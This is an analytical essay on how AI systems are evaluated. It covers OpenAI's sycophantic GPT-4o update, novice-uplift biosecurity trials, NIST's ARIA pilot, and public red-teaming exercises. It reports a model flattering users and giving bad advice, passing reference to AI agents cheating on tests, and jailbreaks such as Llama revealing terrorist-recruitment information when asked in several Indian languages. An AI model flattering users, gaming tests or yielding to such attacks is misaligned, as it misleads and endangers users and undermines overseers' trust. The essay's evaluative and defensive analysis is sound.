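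Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because the users who tried it had liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial separately. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so this signal may have weakened the one that had limited sycophancy. The A/B test also relied partly on user approval, so it was poorly suited to detecting the fault.

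The case suggests that testing with real people is not enough. The A/B test had real users on the real product, but its results were misleading because the company measured whether people liked the model, not whether it was good for them. A sycophancy benchmark without any users might have caught the problem if OpenAI had required one, and the company said it would add such tests to its release process. It also promised to treat faults in behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgment.

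OpenAI's account is good evidence that the tests missed a change in behaviour and that ordinary use revealed it within days. It is much weaker evidence about the consequences for users, since OpenAI does not report how many people the update harmed. A slower problem, such as growing dependence on a companion chatbot, would not have shown up over a weekend.

### Security questions that need participants

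Tests without users can also mislead people who assess misuse. AI models beat experts on several biology benchmarks, so researchers worry that a novice could use a model to acquire dangerous laboratory skills. But these benchmarks test the model's knowledge and don't measure what a novice can do with its help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a supervised laboratory on tasks chosen to represent skills relevant to biosecurity. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The assessors did not know which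 group had produced the work.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Too few people succeeded to show much about whether AI helped or hindered. The researchers had chosen the number of participants expecting success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

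Other measures suggest a small benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further through the steps of each. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and video may teach manual skills better than text. Participants may also have asked the models poor questions, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed the model a picture of their work.

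AI helped far more with tasks on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to solve them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. But the models often did better alone than the novices using them. The Oxford trial showed the same pattern, except that here people still gained a great deal from AI.

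The benchmarks therefore predicted a real effect on computer-based work but were much less useful for predicting laboratory work. Anyone who took a model's expert-level score as proof that novices could do an expert's laboratory work would probably have overestimated the danger in the summer of 2025. But the trial is a poor basis for reassurance now. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models are improving, people are getting better at using them, and an attacker might have more training or better tools than the trial's participants.

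When people get worse results with a chatbot than the model gets on its own, that is bad for a health service but may be good for biosecurity. A health service needs to know what ordinary patients will achieve with the system, so the average result in a user trial is a suitable guide. A security team needs to plan for the most capable person likely to misuse it, so the model's own performance may be the safer estimate, even though most people would fall well short of it.

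### Cause, frequency and rare harm

Because Bean and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, they could attribute the lower scores to the chatbots rather than to the kind of person who uses one. Studies of released products can seldom separate the two. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 sessions with Symptomate, a public website that advises people how urgently they need care. Users could choose between a traditional questionnaire and a version with a language model. If users of the second version more often planned to go to hospital, the language model might have alarmed them, or people who were already worried might have preferred to chat. The records also include only what users intended to do, so they can't be used to check what users did.

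Observation can support a causal claim when someone changes one thing and can change it back. ChatGPT's behaviour worsened with the update, and OpenAI restored the earlier version to correct it, so there is little doubt that the update was responsible. It is harder to say whether the update caused a particular user's bad decision, because people also make bad decisions without a chatbot.

Trials are less reliable for estimating how often an outcome will occur in real use. The Oxford researchers gave ten scenarios roughly equal weight, but real patients have far more colds than brain haemorrhages. Suppose a chatbot leads people to the right action in 80 per cent of colds and 20 per cent of haemorrhages. A trial with equal numbers of each would give a figure of 50 per cent, but if patients had 99 colds for every haemorrhage, the real figure would be 79.4 per cent. Records from a released product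 reflect the real mix of cases, but they usually don't include the correct answer. They may also leave out patients who never reply, as Penda's follow-up calls did.

Rare harm is the hardest to find in a trial. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial the size of Oxford's would have only about a 12 per cent chance of including one such person. It would need about 30,000 participants for a 95 per cent chance. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophantic update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the same rate would mean 50,000 people seriously harmed. Complaints and incident reports might reveal some of these cases.

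Even then, a few cases don't establish that the system caused the harm. In the second Nairobi trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital, and independent reviewers linked none of these cases to the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes the tool as safe. Agweyu and colleagues are more careful in their discussion, where they write that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and that the lack of a difference in their trial does not show the two groups were equally safe.

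A company can get some of the benefits of both methods by releasing a product to a randomly chosen group first and tracking what happens to them. Penda did this with half its clinicians. OpenAI's A/B test also compared groups of real users, and could have been far more informative if the company had checked a sample of the conversations for flattery and bad advice. Such a test would still expose people to the product's faults, so the developer would need to look for serious ones beforehand, using methods that don't involve users.

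## Can evaluation in context be repeatable, comparable and quick

The clinic's red team can repeat its email attack in an afternoon whenever the developer changes the model. A study of the clinic's staff takes weeks, because researchers must recruit participants, watch them work and interpret what they did. A critic can therefore agree with sociotechnical researchers about the causes of harm and still object that their methods are too slow and expensive, too tied to one place and too dependent on judgement.

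New models arrive faster than such studies finish. Gringras's experiment with scaffolds used models from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6. In July FAR.AI attacked Claude Fable 5, and in September Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. An eight-month field study of Opus 4.6 that began in February would have ended after all three newer models had appeared. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots, published in 2026, tested models from 2024.

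The cost also grows with the number of clinics and model updates. If results from one clinic don't hold in another, a health service with 200 clinics needs 200 studies, or 800 a year if the developer updates its model four times a year. No health service would pay for that, so its managers would probably rely on a benchmark and the vendor's assurances. Two researchers who watch the same receptionist may also disagree about whether she is checking the drafts or only opening them, and a developer that disputes their findings can't repeat the session they observed.

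Supporters of broader testing concede some of this objection. According to *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), developing and calibrating safety evaluations takes many years. To answer the objection, supporters must show that tests with people can follow a standard procedure, produce comparable results, and finish while the results still matter.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

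NIST has tried to build such a procedure through its research programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which studies what happens when people use AI in controlled but realistic conditions. The plan for the pilot, ARIA 0.1, is dated May 2024 (NIST, *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan*), and the report on it came eighteen months later (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). Five organisations submitted seven applications, and NIST tested them on three tasks.

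In the TV Spoilers task, an application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner it had to suggest food that suited the user's diet, and in Pathfinder it had to help plan a trip. A spoiler stood in for private or dangerous information, an unsuitable recipe for harmful bias in personalised advice, and an invented landmark for any confident-sounding falsehood. The pilot doesn't establish that these harmless substitutes work as tests of the more serious risks, and an application that keeps a plot twist secret may still reveal a patient's record.

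Each task had a guardrail that specified what the application could tell the user and what it had to withhold. An application could violate the guardrail by revealing an ending or by refusing to name other series an actor had appeared in. An application that refused every request would therefore have failed, though it would have scored perfectly on FAR.AI's jailbreak test.

NIST tested the applications in three ways. In what it calls model testing, an engineer typically ran a short script of prompts through the complete application. Red teamers tried to break the guardrails, for example by getting Pathfinder to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers chose a series, a meal or a trip that interested them and chatted until they had the information they needed. Red teamers and field testers then filled in questionnaires. According to NIST's full report (2025), seven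 trained annotators produced 1,582 sets of judgements on 508 of the resulting dialogues.

The report includes the prompts, instructions and questionnaires, so another laboratory could run the same tests. However, a separate red-teaming report from the ARIA programme remained unpublished. ARIA is for research only, and its programme lead told AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, that it is not designed for oversight or certification.

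### How the measurement tree works

NIST combined the expert labels and user ratings in a measurement tree, which reduces many judgements to one score that a reader can trace back to the original judgements. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) built trees for three of the applications. Their score measures the risk that an application will not do its job properly and consistently, which is narrower than the risk that it will harm someone.

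The lowest level of the tree contains single answers, such as an annotator's verdict on one dialogue or a user's rating of how helpful the application was. The researchers converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. They summarised the answers to each question, then combined these summaries into one expert score and one user score. Red teaming and field testing each have a result that is the average of their two scores. Model testing involved no users, so its result is the expert score alone. The overall score is the highest of the three test results.

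For the travel application, the red-team sessions scored 3.52 from experts and 2.24 from the red teamers themselves, an average of 2.88. The field sessions scored 3.06 from experts and 1.67 from users, an average of 2.36. Model testing scored 0.72. The overall score is the highest of the three, 2.88.

Taking the highest result makes sense in a test for risk, because good performance on scripted prompts doesn't offset bad performance with users. But the smallest and least reliable sample may then decide the overall score.

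### Three applications

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The worst score came from a different test each time. Scripted prompts alone would have made the travel application look almost free of problems. In model testing it received the best possible score for basic functioning, response quality and up-to-date information, but annotators recorded more guardrail violations when people used it, whether or not those people were attacking it.

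The television application did worst with ordinary users. Their typical rating for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction was 5, the middle of the scale, which suggests indifference more than anger. Users and experts also differed on the guardrail. The typical user strongly disagreed that the application had revealed spoilers, which gives a risk score of 0, but the experts' score for violations in field sessions was 3.26. People who haven't seen a series may not recognise a spoiler. The experts also counted permitted information that the application withheld, which the questionnaire didn't cover.

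Greenberg and colleagues suggest three reasons why the meal planner did badly on the script but much better with people. Users may have missed faults that the experts noticed, the application may have handled scripted prompts badly, or the script may not have resembled real use. Experts also judged the field sessions and scored them 3.56, compared with 6.30 for the script. Faults missed by users can't explain a difference between two expert scores, so much of it must come from the application's response to the script, the choice of prompts or chance.

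### How much weight the scores can bear

The table can't show that the travel application is safer than the meal planner. NIST warns that comparing the columns of its results is not meaningful, because each column describes a different application and a different task. A comparison would require testing at least two applications on the same task and estimating how much each score might vary by chance. Greenberg and colleagues had no estimate of that variation and declined to rank the models.

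The samples were small. The user ratings came from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. The scripts contained three prompts for television, five for travel and eight for meals. The meal planner's score of 6.30 is based on those eight prompts, most of which are variations on a request for 4 July hamburgers and hot dogs. This is too little evidence to describe how an application plans meals in general.

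The finding that a different test gave the highest risk score for each application is also fragile. To combine scores from the questions that field testers answered, the researchers took the median, or middle score. For the television application, the five scores were 0, 1.67, 5, 5 and 5, so the median was 5 and the mean was 3.33. If the researchers had used the mean, as they did for the experts' labels, the field-testing result would have fallen from 4.29 to 3.46, below the red-team result of 3.55. Red teaming would then have given the highest risk score for two of the three applications. The more dependable finding is that scripted prompts gave the lowest risk score for two applications and the highest for the other, so they were a poor guide to the results of the other tests.

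Experts' scores for superfluous information barely differed between the three applications. They were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in the field sessions, and 4.69 for all three in the red-team sessions. Three models working on different tasks should have produced more varied scores, so these figures may reflect the annotators' habits or the way the researchers scaled the answers.

The expert annotators often could not reach a verdict on the guardrails. Of 964 risk assessments, they found a violation in 185 and none in 445. They could not decide in another 111, and made no determination in the remaining 223 because of an earlier answer. Even if every firm verdict was correct, the true share of violations among the 741 assessments where annotators reached the question could therefore be anywhere from 25 to 40 per cent.

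NIST's *ARIA Annotation*, a training presentation, describes how feedback, calibration and quality checks should make such judgements repeatable. In a smaller set of 267 calibrated verdicts, none was undetermined and 18 per cent were violations. Calibration seems to have helped the annotators decide, but their verdicts could still be wrong, and the smaller set may have contained easier cases.

NIST also decided after the testing which questions would count towards the score. In future evaluations, it plans to choose them at the design stage, and also to weight them and report uncertainty. Researchers who choose after seeing the answers can, even unintentionally, pick the questions that give a more striking result.

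The pilot answers part of the objection. NIST showed that evaluators can put several applications through one procedure that includes ordinary users. The tree also lets anyone challenge the evaluators' judgements, for example by recalculating the television score with a mean instead of a median. To show that the results are repeatable, NIST would still have to test the same application twice, with different users and annotators, and get similar scores.

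NIST has since turned to guidance for other evaluators. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), a draft released for comment in August, proposes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* (Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues, 2026), released in September, sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

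Both should make the procedure easier to reuse, but the more an organisation adapts an assessment, the harder it becomes to compare with others. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST division chief Mark Przybocki says the institute values both general and context-specific evaluation. According to the article, future versions of ARIA will let agencies adjust scores to their own tolerance for risk. Two agencies could then score the same application differently without either being wrong.

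### Context specification, CIRCLE and FRAME

Three proposals from 2026 are meant to keep the detail of a local study while making its results useful elsewhere. Context specification helps an organisation decide what to measure, CIRCLE organises the evaluation from planning to monitoring, and FRAME would supply shared participants and testing facilities. Reva Schwartz, who helped design ARIA, co-wrote all three, so they don't provide independent support for one another.

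*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) illustrates its method with an invented rail operator that employs 1,000 people. The operator wants an AI system to rank applicants for rail operations controller and a chatbot to answer recruiters' questions about them. Before choosing a test, it would interview recruiters and managers, map its hiring process and collect its policies. A language model could help search the documents, but people usually reveal informal habits only in conversation.

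Suppose the interviews suggest that busy recruiters will accept the top-ranked applicants. The evaluators would call this concern over-reliance and decide what would count as evidence of it. They might record how often recruiters overrule the ranking, and whether recruiters read the chatbot's summary before the application. The evaluators put all this in a document called a Context Brief, which also lists the people affected, the decisions at stake and anything still uncertain.

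The brief also separates questions that can be answered by automated tests from those that require studying people. A computer can test whether the system ranks two equally qualified applicants differently, but someone has to observe recruiters to see whether they defer to it. This could reduce costs, because the operator would pay for a field study only where it needs one. But Holmes and colleagues accept that organisations often lack the necessary expertise and that their internal documents may be incomplete or out of date.

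*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) makes this preparation the start of a longer process. The name stands for Contextualize, Identify, Represent, Compare, Learn and Extend. Across these stages, evaluators agree on what matters, design the tests, run them, analyse the results, explain them to the people who must act on them and keep monitoring the system. The paper presents the process as a way to carry out the validation part of TEVV. The process is meant to produce evidence that can be compared across sites, because every site uses the same definitions and scoring rules.

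In *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, Briggs, Westling and Skeadas show how this might work in schools worried about pupils' over-reliance on a chatbot. Pupils would spend 10 to 15 minutes on a task such as an AI-generated grammar quiz. Evaluators would then answer yes or no to statements about each session, such as whether the pupil asked the chatbot if an answer was right, and combine the results from many classrooms. In a separate one-day workshop, teachers, pupils and IT staff would act as red teamers and try to make the chatbot do all the work.

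Yes-or-no answers are easy to add up but can lose the context that the method is meant to capture. A pupil who asks if an answer is right counts as a yes whether she is checking something she doubts, which Briggs and colleagues consider reasonable, or has stopped thinking for herself. A figure from 100 classrooms instead of one would be more precise, but it would not better measure how many pupils rely on the chatbot too much. To measure that, evaluators would have to combine several yes-or-no statements into a score and check it against longer observation of some of the same pupils.

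Schwartz and colleagues admit that CIRCLE is slower and takes more resources than automated tests, and that many teams may be unable to use it alone. FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation at Virginia State University, is meant to spread that burden. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a "testing sandbox" in which thousands of people would use commercial AI systems remotely for realistic tasks. An automated script would run the same tasks so that researchers could compare its results with people's. A "metrics hub" would publish measures such as how often people overrule the AI, redo its work or give up on it.

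With a panel already in place, researchers could test a new model with people without recruiting participants from scratch. Sponsors would pay for trials, and many organisations could use the results. Schwartz and Waters say sponsors may pose questions but will not control the methods, analysis or decisions to publish.

The savings come partly from moving the test out of the workplace. FRAME would recreate an organisation's work for a suitable panel, such as qualified nurses, instead of using the organisation's internal data. A nurse at home, though, has no patients waiting and no colleague who needs the computer. Her results may still be more informative than a benchmark, but somebody would have to check them against results from a real clinic.

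FRAME's planners also hope to automate some evaluations with simulated users based on records of real ones. Simulated patients in the Oxford study did better than people and varied less. Records of real behaviour might make simulations more realistic, but simulations based on how people used an older model may not predict how they will use a newer one.

None of the three proposals includes results from a full trial. The rail operator and the schools are hypothetical, and FRAME is still developing its facilities. Of these schemes, only ARIA 0.1 has run a comparable combination of tests, and it used proxy tasks instead of real workplaces. FRAME addresses cost most directly, but its plan doesn't show what a trial would cost or whether enough sponsors would pay for one.

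### Using records that already exist

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) warns against assuming that complaints, incident reports and usage logs can replace a new study, even though this could save companies much of the expense. It argues that data collected to monitor a system or satisfy a regulator can support a comparison only after somebody has stated the claim and shown that the data fit it.

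Driverless cars are one example. California has required companies that test them to report disengagements, which occur when the automated driving system gives up or loses control of the car. A company may have fewer disengagements because its car is better or because it tested on easier roads. The reports also left out testing in other states and on private roads. California's motor vehicle department says it did not intend the reports to be used to compare companies.

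Crash reports to the American road safety regulator have different problems. Companies have unequal access to crash information, several reports may describe the same crash, and the counts aren't adjusted for miles driven. Suppose one company reports 20 crashes in 10 million miles and another reports 5 in 1 million. The first has four times as many crashes but a lower rate, 2 per million miles compared with 5. Even the rates would be misleading if the first company drove mainly in dry weather and the second in snow.

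A study of Waymo's driverless taxis came closer to a fair comparison. It compared their crashes over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers. The result depends on whether those benchmarks match the roads and conditions Waymo drives in. Severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference in how often they happen would take hundreds of millions of miles.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the conditions a comparison needs. It would specify the capability in question, the outcome that represents it, the number of opportunities for that outcome, the setting, how events were recorded, the standard of comparison and who controls the data. The operator usually has the most complete records but also an interest in the result, so outsiders need enough access to check the analysis.

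The clinic could apply this to its letters. Suppose it receives 20 complaints about 10,000 AI-drafted letters, while a neighbouring clinic without AI receives 5 complaints about 5,000 letters. The first clinic's rate is 2 per thousand and the second's is 1. Before blaming the assistant, the clinic would need to know whether both clinics' letters cover equally complicated treatments, and whether both make it equally easy to complain and count complaints in the same way. Even then, the rates would measure complaints rather than misunderstandings.

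Lin and colleagues want companies to plan these records before deployment, because nobody can later recover information that the system never stored. Penda Health did something similar in Nairobi when it recorded the warnings its program would have given the comparison group. Such planning lets a company collect evidence quickly and cheaply during ordinary work. The contract is only a concept so far, and it can't make up for records that lack a suitable comparison.

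### Lessons from aviation and medicine

Other industries routinely run slow tests with people. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) draw three lessons from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals. Measurements must apply to performance in the real world, researchers must keep refining them, and the field must establish institutions and norms for evaluation. They criticise both current approaches, static benchmarks because their validity is doubtful and case-by-case studies because they rarely scale.

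These lessons make ARIA's faults seem less serious. Vague verdicts and too few prompts in a first attempt are reasons to improve the measurements, provided that somebody runs the tests again. The lessons also weaken the complaint about judgement. Doctors in a drug trial have to judge whether a patient has improved, and researchers deal with this by fixing the criteria in advance, hiding who received the drug and having more than one person assess difficult cases. AI evaluators can do the same, and the Nairobi researchers already used blind ratings.

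The comparison with drugs and aircraft is less helpful on speed. A drug's chemical composition stays the same after its trial, and an airline may fly one type of aircraft for decades, so an expensive test stays useful for a long time. But an AI developer can replace a model a few weeks after a trial begins. Institutions could pay for more trials and agree on their rules, but they can't make the results stay useful for longer.

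### After the model changes

Some findings still hold after the model changes. If the clinic's receptionist approves all the drafts in one batch at the end of the day, she may well keep doing so after an update, and the clinic needn't repeat a week of observation to check. It could rerun its scripted prompts and recorded attacks on the day of the update. But an update that improves the drafts may also make her less careful.

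The clinic could check for this by planting 50 errors in the drafts after each update. If staff caught 45 in one round and only 10 in the next, the drop would be obvious. But to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 85 per cent, the clinic would need nearly 700 planted errors in each round, more than a small practice could manage. Several clinics with the same assistant could pool their results if they planted similar errors and their staff worked in similar ways.

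Other harms take time to develop, so no method can observe them quickly. A school that wants to know whether pupils write worse after a year with a chatbot has to wait a year, and by then it will probably be using a different model. Its study could still inform decisions about chatbots in general, but the results would come too late to show whether this year's update is safe to install.

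## Who decides what counts as harm and who does the testing

Whatever the testing method, someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, that Google had been adding words about diversity to users' requests so that pictures of chief executives, for example, would not show only white men. This change would have passed a test for stereotypes but failed one for historical accuracy.

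AI companies usually decide what counts as harm and who tests for it in their own products, and governments decide this for the institutes that test AI on their behalf. Critics argue that both have chosen too narrowly and have given the people whom AI might harm little say.

### The comparison with content moderation

Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research argue that red teaming is repeating the early history of content moderation, the work of deciding which social media posts to remove. Social media companies learned from complaints and press coverage that people were posting things nobody had planned for. They first asked their own engineers and other employees to judge the posts, often by little more than gut feeling. These employees recognised some harms easily but often underestimated those faced by women, ethnic minorities and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities.

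AI companies have drawn up their lists of harms in much the same way. Red teams started work while their colleagues were still deciding which harms to look for, so they made their own lists. Their categories closely resemble the moderators' and include graphic violence, hate speech, self-harm, child abuse and misinformation. Companies seldom explain how they chose the categories or why their staff are the right people to judge them. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts, but most came from cybersecurity or from "trust and safety", the industry's name for combating abuse on online services.

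The platforms later passed much of their moderation to contractors, who had less job security and fewer protections. Gillespie and colleagues see the same shift beginning in red teaming. For an early study, Anthropic hired several hundred untrained crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and told them to make a chatbot behave badly. Smaller companies can buy red teaming from specialist firms. Permanent employees are more secure, but they may be unable to refuse an assignment, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from speaking publicly. These agreements also affect the public, because a tester who has signed one can't easily warn anyone if the company ignores what she found.

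The work can also harm the people who do it. Moderators who spent their days viewing violence and abuse developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and some sued their employers. Red teamers may see similar material and also have to think of ways to produce it, for instance by posing as a sex trafficker. Gillespie and colleagues warn that this can cause moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values. Employers can offer warnings, breaks, counselling and a choice of topics, but workers who fear for their jobs may not ask for help. Automated red teaming would expose fewer people to such material, though it might draw attention and money away from the testers who remain.

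The essay states that it is not based on any empirical study of its own. The psychological harm to moderators is well documented, but there is little research on red teamers. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024), a workshop proposal whose organisers included staff from OpenAI and Microsoft, says that few researchers, if any, had studied red teaming itself and that non-disclosure agreements often hid it from view. Three of the essay's four authors also helped to organise the workshop, so the two documents are not independent sources.

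The comparison between red teamers and content moderators fits some red teamers better than others. A red teamer who spends all day getting a model to write racist abuse has a job much like a moderator's, but one who hides instructions in an email to steal a patient's record may never see anything disturbing.

AI companies also have commercial reasons to find harmful outputs, as Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge. Businesses want customer service chatbots that don't invent facts, and the first company to provide dependable ones could win a large share of the market. But this incentive is weaker when the harm falls on someone who never uses the product, such as a job applicant whom a client's hiring tool unfairly rejects, because paying customers are less likely to notice it.

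### What red-teaming practitioners reported

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* supplies some of the evidence the essay lacks. It reports interviews with 22 people, 12 who had created their own red-teaming datasets and 10 who had reused existing ones. These datasets are collections of prompts or conversations meant to provoke harmful answers.

Participants who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm and rarely questioned it. They also made their own choices about what to include. One participant selected mostly prompts about illegal activities because he thought false news about celebrities was less serious. Another, who was building a dataset about stigmas, kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. A third removed 100 prompts about copyright from a dataset because he disagreed with their labels. These choices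 may have been sensible, but anyone who sees only a model's overall safety score won't know about them.

The participants often found it hard to say whether an answer was harmful. One researcher working abroad was unsure about prompts on smoking cannabis because the law there differed from the law at home. Two others could not decide whether a chatbot had infringed copyright by supplying the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song. When asked whether using a phone for a long time would affect the user's eyesight, one model gave a harsh and sarcastic warning in English but told the user in Chinese not to worry and to keep using the phone, so a test in only one language would have missed one of these faults.

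Most participants treated red teaming as a technical search for prompts that work. Nineteen of the 22 tested only single messages, although some said that longer conversations could reveal more. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. One participant thought such experts were necessary for some judgements, such as whether a model's instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Another said OpenAI had cut off his laboratory's access to its models because the tests broke its terms of use. A company can therefore influence who tests its models as well as what its own staff look for.

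The sample limits what the study can show about industry. Fifteen participants were PhD students and only three worked in industry. The researchers had invited 16 people from industry, but most declined or did not reply. They also recruited people who had published or studied red-teaming datasets and left out work on security exploits and code. The interviews are good evidence that public datasets contain their creators' views of harm, but weak evidence about company red teams, which may consult doctors or lawyers without publishing that they do.

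### Opening the tests to the public

Public red teaming brings in people who don't work for the developer. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (August 2024) reported that NIST and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises AI evaluations, were inviting anyone in the United States to take part. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in an online round of the program in September and October 2024. Participants tried to make three language models break the rules of ARIA's television, meal and travel tasks.

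The organisers then chose a team from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise that October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security in Arlington, Virginia. The team attacked products from four organisations, looking for six kinds of risk. It also had to judge whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for red teamers.

*Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, The Decoder's summary of reporting by WIRED, says that around 40 participants found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. Meta's Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other products revealed personal data or gave guidance on cyberattacks. The testers also reported that some of NIST's risk categories were too vague to use.

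The results in Marathi and Telugu are a good reason to recruit testers with varied backgrounds, because an English-speaking team might never have tried those languages. But no company team tested the same products, so the exercise can't show what such a team would have missed. The figure of 139 is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts or any measure of how much harm each method could do. Because the organisers chose people for their scores, they got skilled attackers, who may not share the wider public's concerns.

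People can take part in a test without having a say in what they look for. In the online round, members of the public searched for failures, but NIST had already defined unsafe behaviour in documents it called test packets. The CAMLIS team had somewhat more influence because the organisers asked what it thought of the list of risks.

NIST never published the report on the CAMLIS exercise. According to The Decoder, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected political opposition to work on diversity, while another theory was that the government had become more interested in preventing weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been very difficult even under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

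Anonymous sources are therefore the only evidence for the motive. NIST did publish the ARIA 0.1 report by Amironesei and colleagues during Trump's second term, so officials did not suppress everything from the programme. In its July 2025 AI action plan, the administration called for red teaming much like the CAMLIS exercise, but also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework.

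In late 2024, Singapore's media regulator and Humane Intelligence ran a public exercise to find cultural bias in language models, covering nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues, who include people from both organizations, report that the exercise produced useful data for new benchmarks and argue that other governments could copy the method. Their paper describes how the exercises worked but doesn't give detailed results.

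Singh and colleagues want the public involved earlier. They interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. In a typical exercise, organisers gather a group, give it access to a system, ask it to provoke bad behaviour and then analyse the results. By then, the developer has already decided what to build, and the public can only look for faults.

The report proposes that red teams also examine the company that builds a system and the society that will use it, as military red teams examine a whole plan. It says organisers should be accountable for how they respond to the findings. It also calls for a wider discussion of what level of safety people can reasonably expect, starting with the harms they face in everyday life, so that developers can address these early. One of the two organisations behind the report helped host the DEF CON event, so it has an interest in public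 red teaming, though it is critical of how such events have worked so far.

The clinic could try this before it buys its assistant by showing patients sample letters and asking what would worry or confuse them. They might say that a letter about an abnormal test result fails if it doesn't tell them whom to phone. A developer might not have thought of this rule, but a tester could easily check it. Patients will disagree about other things, such as how bluntly a letter should describe a serious illness. Those too ill to attend a meeting may need the letters most. Someone at the clinic would still have to make the final decision and explain it.

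### Official testing in Britain and the United States

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's tests as covering areas critical to national security and public safety.

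The United States has renamed its own institute twice. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which later published the research on cheating by AI agents. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would evaluate AI abilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

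In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that American diplomats have to use the term too. After this second renaming, the remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost identical to the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

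Neither version of the remit mentions bias or effects on users. The limit to national security excludes most social harms, even those a tester can demonstrate, such as a hiring tool treating equally qualified men and women differently. Some security risks are harder to demonstrate than that, as the laboratory trial with novices found.

CAISSI's security work also faces some difficulties. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that the centre could soften or hide findings to please the technology industry, but others think being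 closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

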